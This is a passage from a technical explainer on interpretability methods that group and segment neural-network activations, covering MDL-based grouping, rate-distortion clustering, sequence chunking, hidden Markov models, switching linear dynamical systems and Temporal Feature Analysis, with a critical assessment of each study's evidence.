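Each time a group matters, the description must name it, which takes log₂ k bits, and list its pieces, each of which adds α to the description length. Merging two groups leaves fewer groups to name, but the description must then list the pieces of both whenever either one matters.

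Let s₁₂ be the number of positions where the merged group matters, which is s₁ + s₂ minus the positions where both mattered. With S as the sum of all the sᵢ before merging, the cost changes by

(S − s₁ − s₂) log₂[(k − 1)/k] + s₁₂ log₂(k − 1) − (s₁ + s₂) log₂ k + α [s₁₂(r₁ + r₂) − s₁r₁ − s₂r₂]

Suppose there are 1,024 single pieces and each matters at 100 positions. Two of them matter together at 80 positions, so the merged group matters at 120. The first term is −144, because every other piece gets a slightly shorter name. The next two terms add up to −800, because the description names one group 120 times instead of two pieces 100 times each. The last term is 40α, because writing out both pieces at all 120 positions means writing 240 pieces instead of 200. Merging the two pieces shortens the description if α is below 23.6.

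| Positions where each piece matters | Positions where both matter | Change in cost | Merge if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | −944 + 40α | 23.6 |
| 100 | 0 | −144 + 200α | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0 | −144 + 20α | 7.2 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the rule. There is no reason to treat two pieces that never matter together as one mechanism. At α = 5, the rule keeps them apart if each matters at 100 positions but favours merging them if each matters at only 10. Merging slightly shortens the names of all the other pieces, by the same amount in both cases. It also means writing out an unneeded piece whenever either one matters, which adds less in total when the pieces are rare.

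The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and repeatedly merges a pair, choosing at random but strongly favouring mergers that give the shortest description. When only one group is left, it returns to the point where further merging began to lengthen the description. The researcher doesn't set the number of groups directly, but it depends on α, which the researcher does choose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing α by deciding how often one piece should matter, given that another does, before the two merge. For a large number of groups and two equally common pieces, a threshold of 80% corresponds to an α of 2 log₂ k, or 20 in the example.

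The researchers seldom used the groups. The individual pieces were usually understandable on their own, and the researchers did not tune α carefully. The rule also counts only pieces that matter at the same token position, so it could miss a mechanism whose parts operate at different positions, such as an attention head that copies from an earlier token. The method can return a number of mechanisms, but the paper provides little evidence about whether that number is right.

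### Trading bits against error

Cho and colleagues also let an optimisation determine the number of groups, but they group the different texts a model might write after a single prompt. For each of 300 ambiguous questions, they sampled 500 answers from the language model Qwen3-8B. They described each answer n by two vectors. The first, eₙ, comes from a separate model and represents the answer's meaning. The second, aₙ, contains attributions, which measure how much each transcoder entry active on the question contributed, on average, to the answer's tokens.

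Their clustering minimises

H(C) + β [γ Dₑ + (1 − γ) Dₐ]

H(C) is the rate, the average number of bits needed to say which cluster an answer belongs to. Dₑ and Dₐ are the distortions, the average distances from an answer to its cluster's centre in meaning and in attribution. The formula weights answers by their probability under the model. γ sets the balance between meaning and attribution, and β sets how many bits each unit of distortion counts as. Unlike a full two-part code, the formula doesn't count the bits needed to describe the centres.

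The algorithm starts with one cluster. It splits a cluster when the weighted fall in error exceeds the rise in the rate, and removes one when the fall in the rate exceeds the weighted rise in error. Splitting a cluster with 40% of the probability into two equal halves, for example, adds 0.4 bits to the rate. For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", the algorithm found three clusters at β = 0.5, five at 0.75 and nine at 1, so the number of patterns depends on the choice of β. The three clusters differed in style, such as whether the answer went on to describe a band, while the named artists varied widely within each.

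Equal weights for meaning and attribution also don't give them equal influence, because the two distances have different scales. At γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the average distortion was 0.18 for meaning and 9.15 for attribution, compared with 0.26 and 18.85 with essentially one cluster. Clustering reduced the attribution term roughly a hundred times as much as it reduced the meaning term, so attribution largely determined the cluster boundaries at this setting.

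Cho and colleagues compared their clusters with k-means on meaning alone and on attribution alone, choosing the number of k-means clusters to match the rate. Their method had the lowest combined distortion in 94% of settings, but they scored every method by the quantity that theirs minimises. They measured attribution error by absolute differences, which medians minimise, whereas k-means uses means, which minimise squared differences. This probably explains why their method had an attribution distortion of 18.85 with essentially one cluster, while k-means on attributions never got below 24.7 even with several. Using medians for the baselines too would show how much the joint clustering contributes.

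They also tested whether the clusters correspond to anything that influences the output. For each cluster, they took the most central answer and selected the 5 or 10 transcoder entries with the largest attributions. They then scaled these entries' contributions while the model read the question, from removing the positive ones to doubling them. If the entries matter for the cluster, the model's scores for the cluster's answers should rise as the scaling moves from removal toward doubling.

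| Source of the entries | Rank correlation between strength and change in score |
|---|---|
| Central answer of a joint cluster | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Random answer from a joint cluster | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Central answer of a k-means cluster by meaning | −0.13 to 0.05 |

The ranges cover nine settings of β and γ, and the central answer of a joint cluster did best in each. In a cluster of answers about a television show's production budget, amplifying the entries from the central answer raised the average score of ten other answers by 0.60, compared with 0.07 for entries from a random answer. The entries therefore influence related answers as well as the one they came from, although the correlations are modest. The steering test did not include clusters based on attribution alone, so it doesn't show that combining attribution with meaning helped. Cho and colleagues caution that a successful intervention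 does not prove that only the chosen entries would work.

### Does the shortest description reveal the model's own parts?

The shortest description of a network's activity should plausibly match the parts the network uses. If a network uses the same part on many inputs, its activity contains a regularity, and describing that part once is shorter than describing its effects each time. For the eight groups of points and the pen strokes, the shortest description did match the structure that people would recognise.

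In both cases, though, the code suited the data. If the 1,000 points lay on a thin ring instead, a code that can describe only clusters would split the ring into many short arcs, while a code that can describe a circle would need one centre and one radius. Applying the MDL principle would therefore give many patterns with the first code and one with the second. A researcher who does not know what form a network's computations take cannot be sure of having chosen the right kind of code.

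The choice of what to describe also matters. Similar vectors can come from different neurons, as the small invented network in the first section showed, so compressing the vectors can't reveal which parts of the network produced them.

A sparse description can also reproduce a model's output fairly well without following the model's own steps. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all of their model's MLPs with transcoders trained to reproduce the final output. Some of these transcoders learned from inputs that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. With inputs of that kind, the best of them raised the model's loss by only 0.32, but when they received the original model's activations instead, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. A faithful copy of each MLP should do at least as well on the original activations, so the researchers conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for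 one another's errors.

Describing the weights avoids some of this, because every combination of pieces is a possible setting of the original network. But Bushnaq and colleagues want a short account of the computation the weights perform on an input, and they note that a short list of the weights used is only a proxy for that. They know of no principled general measure of how simple such a computation is.

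Finally, the answer depends on how often a pattern occurs in the recording. Describing one centre for activation vectors of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. If the centre saves 100 bits per occurrence, the pattern has to occur at least 656 times to shorten the description. A pattern that occurs 500 times would be missed, but it would become a separate cluster if the researcher recorded twice as much of the same text, even though the network had not changed. Compression is therefore most likely to miss rare operations, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

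Bushnaq and colleagues give the clearest example of a compact description that isn't faithful to the network. For every text in the training data, one could invent a component that produces the right output and declare it the only one that matters for that text. A last component would make the total equal the original weights. Exactly one component would be active on each input and the outputs would match perfectly, but the components would amount to a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. A penalty on dictionary size would count against this table, but VPD instead excludes it by requiring the output on each input to stay the same whichever of the supposedly irrelevant components remain in place. The invented components would fail this requirement because they would interfere with one another.

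VPD meets this requirement only in part. When the researchers spent 20 steps searching for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. They argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can also exploit slight interference from pieces that play almost no role, but they don't say how much robustness is enough.

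## How is a stream of activity cut into segments and states?

The clustering methods described so far ignore the order of the vectors, so shuffling a recording would not change the groups k-means looks for. To find a recurring sequence, a method has to use that order. It can turn the vectors into symbols and look for repeated strings, or it can assume that the network moves between a few hidden states and estimate when it switches. Both kinds of method find regularities in networks, but there is much less evidence that the boundaries they draw mark changes in the computation.

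### Merging symbols that occur together

*Discrete sequence chunking*, which Wu and colleagues designed for small networks, first sorts each neuron's activations into a few numbered levels. In a network with 12 neurons, each activation vector becomes a string of 12 digits, such as 221103343111, and each distinct string counts as one symbol. The algorithm counts how often each pair of symbols occurs side by side, merges the most frequent pairs into new symbols, and processes the sequence again with the larger vocabulary. It repeats this until no pair is frequent enough to merge. Some text compressors and tokenizers work the same way.

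In the following example, each digit stands for a whole vector, and in each round the algorithm merges one pair that occurs at least twice.

| Round | Merged pair | Sequence | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 2 3 1 2 4 1 2 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 2 becomes P | P 3 P 4 P 3 | 6 |
| 2 | P 3 becomes Q | Q P 4 Q | 4 |

Q now stands for the recurring segment 1 2 3, and the remaining P marks the one place where 1 2 is followed by 4 instead of 3. The definitions of P and Q take two symbols each, so the full description has eight symbols, only one fewer than the original. Wu and colleagues' method doesn't count the symbols in the definitions. The researcher chooses how often a pair must occur to get its own symbol.

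Wu and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network with 12 hidden units that learned to predict the next letter. In one test, the training text consisted of copies of the word ABCD separated by runs of 1 to 20 Es. A, B, C and D each produced one string of digits, while E produced many, probably because the network's state also depended on earlier letters. A table that matched strings to letters identified every letter in new text, which is unsurprising because the network computes each state directly from the current letter and the previous state.

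Replacing the network's hidden state is a stronger test. After an E and an A, the network predicts B. When Wu and colleagues gave it B as input with the hidden state that normally follows A, it predicted C. Given C with the state that follows B, it predicted D, and given D with the state that follows C, it predicted E. The network therefore uses these states to remember where it is in the word.

In another experiment, two identical networks learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN and then trained on the new word ABCDLMN. Whenever one of them received D, the researchers replaced its state with the one that occurs after J and K, which makes the network predict L. This network predicted the new text more accurately than the unaltered one. Part of the advantage was guaranteed, because the replacement itself produces the correct prediction after D. Replacing only the input did not help, so the advantage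 came from replacing the state. Both experiments replaced the state at a single step, so they support the symbols the method starts with more than the longer segments it builds from them.

An untrained network also produces segments, because repetition in the input causes repetition in its states. To see what training adds, Wu and colleagues used the words CDAB, AB and ABCD, in which the correct prediction after the same letters depends on context. The trained networks had more distinct states and more recurring segments than the untrained ones, and the number of segments in the sequence was close to the number of words. But the dictionary of segments was larger than the real vocabulary. The networks may have represented one word in several ways, or the method may have used too many levels per neuron, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

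The method doesn't scale to large models. With five levels per neuron, 12 neurons already allow 244 million different strings, and with 4,096 neurons two vectors would almost never produce the same string. For LLaMA-3, Wu and colleagues used the dictionary of single vectors described earlier and left segments of several tokens to future work.

### Hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) doesn't need exact matches. It assumes that at every step the network is in one of K hidden states, and that each state produces activation vectors from its own probability distribution. A *transition matrix* T gives the probability of moving from state i to state j:

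T(i, j) = P(next state is j | current state is i)

Under the "Markov" assumption, the next state depends only on the current one. The model infers the hidden states from the vectors and the transitions together.

Suppose we record one number per step. State 1 produces values around 0 and state 2 produces values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the network stays in its current state with probability 0.9. In the middle of a long stretch near 0, we record a value of 1.2. Clustering by distance assigns it to state 2 because it is closer to 2 than to 0. In the HMM, the value is 1.5 times as likely under state 2, but switching there and back has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, compared with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for staying in state 1. Overall, state 1 is therefore about 54 times as likely. Only a value above about 3.2 would make a one-step visit to state 2 more likely. This smoothing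 removes noise, but it can also hide a real operation that takes a single step.

### Switching linear dynamical systems

In an HMM of this kind, the vectors in each state scatter around a fixed average. A *switching linear dynamical system* (SLDS) instead gives each hidden state, now called a *regime*, its own rule for how the activity changes:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + b + noise

Here z(t) is the activation vector at step t, A is a matrix and b is a vector. Each regime has its own A, b and noise level, and a transition matrix gives the probabilities of switching between regimes.

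If each vector is a single number, regime 1 might halve it at every step (A = 0.5, b = 0) and regime 2 might add 1 (A = 1, b = 1). A value of 4 probably belongs to regime 1 if the next value is close to 2, and to regime 2 if the next value is close to 5. The same vector can therefore belong to different regimes, which isn't possible when vectors are clustered individually.

Researchers usually fit these models with a loop called *expectation–maximisation*:

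1. Start with a rough guess for each regime's rule and for the transition matrix.
2. Infer the regimes. For each step, calculate the probability of every regime from the whole sequence, including later steps. The usual procedure is the forward–backward algorithm.
3. Refit the dynamics. For each regime, find the A and b that best predict the next vector, weighting each step by its probability of belonging to that regime. Update the noise and the transition matrix from the same probabilities.
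4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results hardly change.

Each round of the basic loop never lowers the data's probability under the model, but the loop can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. As with k-means, the researcher has to choose the number of regimes. Researchers reduce the vectors to a few dimensions first, because with 4,096 numbers per vector, a single matrix A would have 16.8 million entries.

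The transition matrix also determines how long a regime lasts. If the network stays in it with probability p at each step, a visit lasts exactly k steps with probability p^(k−1) × (1 − p), and the average length is

expected stay = 1 / (1 − p)

A p of 0.70 gives an average stay of 3.3 steps, and 0.82 gives 5.6. The conversion is less exact when p is itself an average. For example, two regimes with p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 have expected stays of 2 and 10 steps, which average 6, but converting their average p of 0.7 gives only 3.3.

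### Regimes from sentence to sentence

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) to the internal states of eight language models as they reasoned in writing. They saved the final layer's vector at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. They reduced the vectors to 40 dimensions, which kept about half the variance.

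A single linear rule for predicting the next state explained 51% of the variation (R² = 0.51). Its errors formed several clumps instead of one, which suggested that the activity followed more than one rule. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and a similar measure both favored four regimes, each with its own rule. With four regimes, the R² on new texts was 0.68. In a separate comparison, the full model reached 0.74, while a version with one regime in the same 40 dimensions reached 0.58. In both cases, the additional regimes raised R² by about 0.16.

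Carson and Reisizadeh define each regime's probability using only the states up to the current sentence, but they report computing it with forward–backward inference, which normally uses later sentences too. If their calculation included the state they were trying to predict, part of the improvement came from already having that state rather than from predicting it.

The data also contain little information about how long regimes last. The roughly 9,800 texts contributed only about four steps each, on average. Carson and Reisizadeh also dropped steps in which the vector changed very little, and the network may well have stayed in the same regime during those steps. They interpret the four regimes as phases such as breaking a problem down or putting together an answer, but a good fit doesn't test whether that interpretation is right.

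The fitted rules transferred better to a new task than to a new model. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics had an R² of 0.73 on the same task and 0.65 on multi-step general-knowledge questions. On Mistral-7B, the same rules had an R² of 0.48 on the mathematics and 0.37 on the questions. The regimes may therefore depend more on the model than on the task.

In another experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into texts of about 50 sentences. A model with three regimes correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether Llama-2-70B would end up affirming the false claim, compared with 55% for a single linear rule. The method was not fully unsupervised, because they first measured how strongly Llama affirmed the claim at each step and chose regimes to match. They also didn't change the network's internal states directly, so all their results concern how well an SLDS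 describes the activity.

### Base models and reasoning models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model to compare four base models with versions trained for reasoning. The reasoning versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B.

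Each model wrote out solutions to problems from four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one covering many subjects. A program split the solutions into sentences at punctuation marks, and the researchers saved the residual-stream vector at the last token of each sentence. They then reduced these vectors with a *time-contrastive encoder*, based on a neuroscience method called CEBRA. Training the encoder minimises

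loss = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

Here z is the encoded vector of one sentence, z⁺ is the vector of a neighbouring sentence, and the z⁻ are vectors of distant sentences or sentences from other problems. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The encoder learns to place neighbouring sentences close together and other sentences far apart. Harrasse and colleagues then fitted an SLDS to the encoded vectors and used BIC to choose the number of regimes.

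They compared the fitted models on four measures:

- *Persistence* is the share of steps in which the regime stays the same.
- The *effective number of states* is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the regimes' frequencies. Five equally common regimes count as 5, while four regimes with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6.
- *Transition structure* is the average distance between a row of the transition matrix and a row in which every regime is equally likely. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.
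- The *spectral gap* measures how quickly the sequence forgets which regime it started in. A smaller gap means slower forgetting.

The table shows averages over the benchmarks, with the base model first in each cell and the reasoning model second. The expected stays are calculated from the average persistence.

| Models | Effective states | Persistence | Expected stay (sentences) | Transition structure | Spectral gap |
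|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 3.3, 5.6 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 4.5, 4.8 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.24, 0.07 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 4.5, 4.3 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.17, 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 3.8, 4.8 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.11 |

Persistence rises clearly for Llama-8B and moderately for the 32B pair, but hardly changes for the other two. Persistence, which the paper's title emphasises, is the only one of the four measures that doesn't change in the same direction in every pair. In the text, Harrasse and colleagues describe a broader reorganisation and treat the rise in transition structure as the most consistent evidence for it.

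Persistence is hard to compare when the number of regimes differs. Random labels would give a persistence of 0.5 with two equally common regimes and 0.2 with five. This may explain some of the results for Qwen-1.5B. Between the base model and the reasoning model, persistence rose from 0.67 to 0.82 on one benchmark and from 0.69 to 0.85 on another, but fell from 0.88 to 0.75 and from 0.89 to 0.76 on the other two. On both benchmarks where it fell, the base model had only two regimes and the reasoning model had five or more.

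Giving both models the same number of regimes doesn't fully solve the problem. With five regimes each, Qwen-14B's persistence rises on all four benchmarks, for example from 0.74 to 0.82 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But Harrasse and colleagues prove that an SLDS with too many regimes can have lower persistence without fitting worse. Suppose a network stays in a real state with probability 0.8, but the fit splits that state into two identical copies and labels each step with one of them at random. The probability of keeping the same label then falls to 0.4. BIC found only about three regimes in Qwen-14B's base model, so using five may make it look less persistent than it is.

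For the eight models in the table, transition structure adds almost no information beyond persistence and the number of states. In a matrix with K regimes that each stay with probability p, the distance is p − 1/K as long as no switch to another regime has a probability above 1/K. With five regimes and p = 0.8, the distance is 0.6 whether each regime always leads to the same successor or leads to the other four equally often. For all eight models, p − 1/K is within 0.02 of the reported value when K is the effective number of states. Transition structure therefore provides little evidence that reasoning models go through their regimes in a more definite order.

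The regimes also don't describe the reasoning models better than the base models. With sentences in their real order, switching between regimes improved the R² over a single linear rule by 0.035 to 0.064 for the reasoning models and by 0.062 to 0.116 for the base models. The base model gained more in all six comparisons, which cover two mathematics benchmarks and the three smaller model pairs.

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could cause persistence, because rewarding whole solutions may favour sticking with one strategy. This explanation doesn't apply directly to the three models that learned from another model's output. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its persistence fell. In the first quarter of training, its effective number of states rose from 2 to 9 on one benchmark and from 5 to 6 on another. These results fit better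 with training producing more regimes than with training making them last longer.

The regimes corresponded to recognisable stages of reasoning. A language model labelled each sentence with a stage, such as checking a result or giving the final answer. In Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. But the labels describe the text, so the match could reflect the sentences' content as well as how the network produced them.

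### Did the encoder create the persistence?

Because the encoder learns to make neighbouring sentences similar, an SLDS fitted to its output will tend to put neighbours in the same regime, even if the network itself has no lasting states. Harrasse and colleagues ran several controls to address this and related concerns.

In the most direct check, the encoder was retrained on pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same solution. With five regimes, the reasoning models still had higher persistence than the base models in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

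| Model and benchmark | Base, neighbours | Base, non-neighbours | Reasoning, neighbours | Reasoning, non-neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The encoder therefore created some of the persistence, especially for Qwen-14B's base model on GSM8K, but it did not create the difference between the models. Across the 12 combinations, the difference ranged from 0.01 for Qwen-14B on MATH-500 to 0.43 for Qwen-1.5B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The retrained encoder still learned to bring together sentences from the same solution. If a regime partly reflects which problem the model is working on, it will persist for that reason.

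Harrasse and colleagues also replaced the encoder with PCA, which ignores sentence order. They report that the base and reasoning models still differed in the same general way, but that persistence was much lower. The stay length of 5.6 sentences therefore depends heavily on the method and is not a fixed property of the network.

Another control removed what the researchers call a persistence prior, a constant κ added to the transition counts during fitting. Removing it changed the effective number of states by at most 0.10, and the transition structure and spectral gap by less than 0.01. But the formula in the paper adds κ to every transition, including switches to other regimes. With 80 stays, 20 switches and κ = 1, the estimated persistence in a two-regime model falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79. Removing a prior of this form is a weak test because it doesn't favour staying in the same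 regime.

Finally, the researchers shuffled the sentences in each solution before fitting the SLDS. For Qwen-14B's reasoning model on GSM8K, the average visit to a regime shrank from 8.0 sentences to 3.0, and the SLDS now predicted the next state worse than a single linear rule. The persistence gap between base and reasoning models also narrowed in all 12 comparisons. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences. But the encoder had already learned from the original order, so shuffling would destroy persistence whether it came from the encoder or the network. Retraining the encoder is the better answer to the circularity objection.

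A separate control compared only GSM8K problems that both models solved, in case correct solutions look different from wrong ones. For Qwen-14B, the average visit lasted 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the reasoning model, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. This comparison also used five regimes for each model, so the splitting problem could still have lowered the base model's figure.

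### Testing the description and testing the network

Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the regimes are interchangeable. They randomly shuffled the fitted pairs of A and b among the regimes, so that a step in regime 1 might follow the rule for regime 3. The predictions became substantially worse for every model and benchmark, especially in later layers.

This test changes only the fitted equations, not the network, though they call it causal. Each A and b was fitted to predict the steps in its own regime, so swapping them between regimes would normally worsen the predictions of any SLDS whose regimes have different rules. The result confirms that the rules differ, but it doesn't show that the network uses them.

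The same limit applies to another comparison, in which the researchers used rules fitted to one model to predict the states of the paired model. Rules from the base models lost 25% of the R² on reasoning models, while rules from the reasoning models lost 17% on base models. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that training reorganises dynamics that the base model already has. This is plausible, but the comparison only measures how well one description fits two sets of recordings.

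To test the network itself, they changed the base model's activations while it generated text. Every 20 tokens, their program encoded the current state, found the nearest regime of the reasoning model, and looked up the most likely next regime. It then calculated which change in the state would favour that regime and added a push in that direction to the residual stream. If the regimes were persistent, the most likely next regime was usually the current one, so many of these pushes would have favoured staying in it.

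The researchers applied this to problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and again gave it eight attempts at each.

| Model | Benchmark | Problems | Solved at least once with the pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 24% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 22% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 33% |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% |

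The base model's comparison figure is 0% in every row only because the researchers selected problems it had failed. Its answers vary between attempts, so it would probably solve some of these problems in a second round without any help. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight.

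Harrasse and colleagues don't report a second round without the pushes or with random pushes of the same size. Random pushes would be especially informative because the program scales nearly every push to the same length, even when the predicted difference between regimes is small. Without these controls, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning model's dynamics.

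The researchers also used the regimes to choose among partly written solutions. A program scored four partial solutions, continued the best one, generated some new solutions and selected a final answer. It beat a vote among complete solutions in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. But the score combined several signals, including a separate measure of reasoning quality. The researchers had also used correct and incorrect solutions to learn which regimes tend to accompany failure. The regimes may be useful for prediction without being steps in the model's computation.

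### What sentence units leave out

Both studies of language models use one vector per sentence. Carson and Reisizadeh found that the state changes much more from sentence to sentence than from token to token, and they interpreted the smaller token-to-token changes as mostly syntactic. Harrasse and colleagues argue that a single token carries too little context to reveal a mode of reasoning. Working with sentences also keeps the data manageable and makes the results easier to read.

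A method that records one state at the end of each sentence can place a regime boundary only where a sentence ends. If a model recalls a formula, substitutes the numbers and calculates the result in one sentence, the method can't separate the three operations or detect that the substitution recurs in other sentences. It also can't isolate operations such as copying a name or closing a bracket, which take a few tokens at most.

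Sentence length also affects persistence. Suppose two models both stay in a regime for 60 tokens on average, but one writes sentences of 20 tokens and the other writes sentences of 10. Their regimes last three and six sentences, so their persistence is 0.67 and 0.83 respectively. This difference is larger than the one between the two versions of Llama-8B. Harrasse and colleagues measure visits in sentences, so their results don't rule out that the reasoning models write shorter sentences.

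Each model also wrote its own solutions, and a text with several sentences checking one result could produce similar states in any model that processes it. Giving both models the same texts would show how much of the difference comes from the text. Dividing those texts into ten-token blocks instead of sentences would give both models the same unit of time and show whether regime changes still tend to coincide with the ends of sentences.

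## How are stable patterns told apart from transitions and drift?

Clustering and segmentation usually label every moment in an activation stream, whether or not the network was in a definite state at the time. Four different things can lie behind such a label:

- In a *held state*, the activity stays near one vector for several steps.
- In a *revisited state*, the activity leaves a vector and later comes back to it.
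- In a *passage*, the activity moves from one state to another.
- In *drift*, the activity changes slowly and never returns.

A network can stay in a state and also return to it later. The distinctions between stable patterns, transitions and drift depend on the timescale, since activity that seems steady over ten tokens may drift over a thousand.

### A climb that looks like a state

Suppose a stream consists of one number per step. It rests at 0 for 20 steps, climbs through 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and then rests at 10 for 20 steps. There are two resting states and one passage, but k-means with three clusters gives this result:

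| Cluster | Values | Steps | Separate visits | Average movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0, 1, 2 | 22 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 3 to 7 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| High | 8, 9, 10 | 22 | 1 | 0.1 |

As usual, the extra cluster lowers the clustering error, here from 71.8 to 19.2, so the error doesn't give it away.

Counting visits helps only partly. The stream visits each cluster once, so it provides no evidence that any of the three states recurs. But if the stream kept going up and down, it would pass through the middle in both directions and so visit it about twice as often as either end.

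Speed is a better check. The stream moves ten times as fast inside the middle cluster as in the other two, and it never stops there. In a real recording, vectors differ from token to token even when little else changes, so one has to compare the speed inside a cluster with the usual speed elsewhere.

The method can also leave some points unassigned, as density-based clustering does. Suppose a point can join a cluster only if at least five points, including itself, lie within 0.5 of it. The rests at 0 and 10 form clusters, and the nine points on the climb stay unassigned. But if the recording contains 20 such climbs, each value from 1 to 9 occurs 20 times and forms its own cluster. Density depends on the total time spent in a place, so one long stay and many short crossings can produce the same density.

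Drift can cause the opposite problem by hiding states that do recur. Suppose a stream alternates every few steps between two states that are 2 apart, while the whole stream rises by 0.01 per step. After 1,000 steps it has risen by 10, so k-means with two clusters mostly separates early steps from late ones. Subtracting a running average over 100 steps makes the two states visible again, but it would also erase a real state that lasted much longer than 100 steps.

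### Do activations drift over a text?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, tested whether language-model activations are *stationary*, meaning that their statistics do not depend on position in the text. They compared the activations of two models with an artificial stationary signal.

The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors at a given position vary from text to text, rose steadily with position in the models and stayed nearly constant in the artificial signal. The correlation between a vector and earlier ones also depended on the position in the text. A combination of the 500 preceding vectors could account for up to 80% of a vector's variance. Some of that is expected by chance, because in a model with 2,304 numbers per vector, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 unrelated vectors would account for about 22% of a vector with no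 preferred direction.

These results mean that a cluster fitted to the start of a text may fit the end poorly. They don't rule out recurring states, because individual texts can return to earlier states even when the average behaviour changes with position.

Lubana and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are badly suited to such data. An SAE's training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token. In probabilistic terms, this is the same as assuming

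P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where z_t is the list of dictionary strengths at token t and R is the sparsity penalty. The probability is a product of one factor per token, so the objective treats the tokens as independent. It also expects about the same number of active entries everywhere, although later vectors vary in more ways.

They also prove that if the activations vary locally in at least as many directions as the SAE has active entries, an accurate SAE must use different sets of entries for some nearby vectors. A smooth change in the activations can then look like a series of distinct states, as the climb did under k-means. But the independence assumption is only a preference, so an SAE's entries can still stay active over many tokens if the activations require it.

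### Separating what the past predicts

*Temporal Feature Analysis*, the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each activation vector into two parts:

x_t ≈ D z_p + D z_n

D is a dictionary shared by both parts. The *predictable* code z_p is a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens, produced by an attention layer trained for this purpose. The *novel* code z_n is sparse, like an ordinary SAE's, and describes what remains after subtracting D z_p. Training minimises

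‖x_t − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + λR(z_n)

so only the novel code pays a penalty for being dense. The name "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the current vector helps to choose how much weight each earlier token gets.

The method reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations about as well as the best of the standard SAEs, explaining 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code. The novel part explained about 65% of the variance. The predictable part explained only 11% to 17%, even though it supplied about three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's length. A likely reason is that residual-stream vectors share an offset, which adds length but not variance.

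To see which part follows slow changes, the researchers split the activations into slow and fast components with equal energy. They then scored how similar the codes were to each component, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

They also generated 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Clustering the predictable codes recovered parts of the narrative, while clustering SAE codes tended to group words such as "and" wherever they occurred. In conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's text from the assistant's and changed smoothly within each turn.

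As with the time-contrastive encoder in the study of reasoning models, part of this smoothness comes from the method, because neighbouring predictable codes mix many of the same earlier tokens. Unlike simple averaging, the attention layer can learn to ignore tokens from before an event boundary, but the comparison was with SAEs that encode each token separately, not with averaging.

The test on *garden-path sentences* has a similar weakness. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "man" as a noun and then reinterpret it as a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The relations between the predictable codes for subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both versions, while those between SAE codes changed a great deal. The researchers conclude that the predictable code reflects the correct reading, but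 a code that was insensitive to the ambiguity would give the same result.

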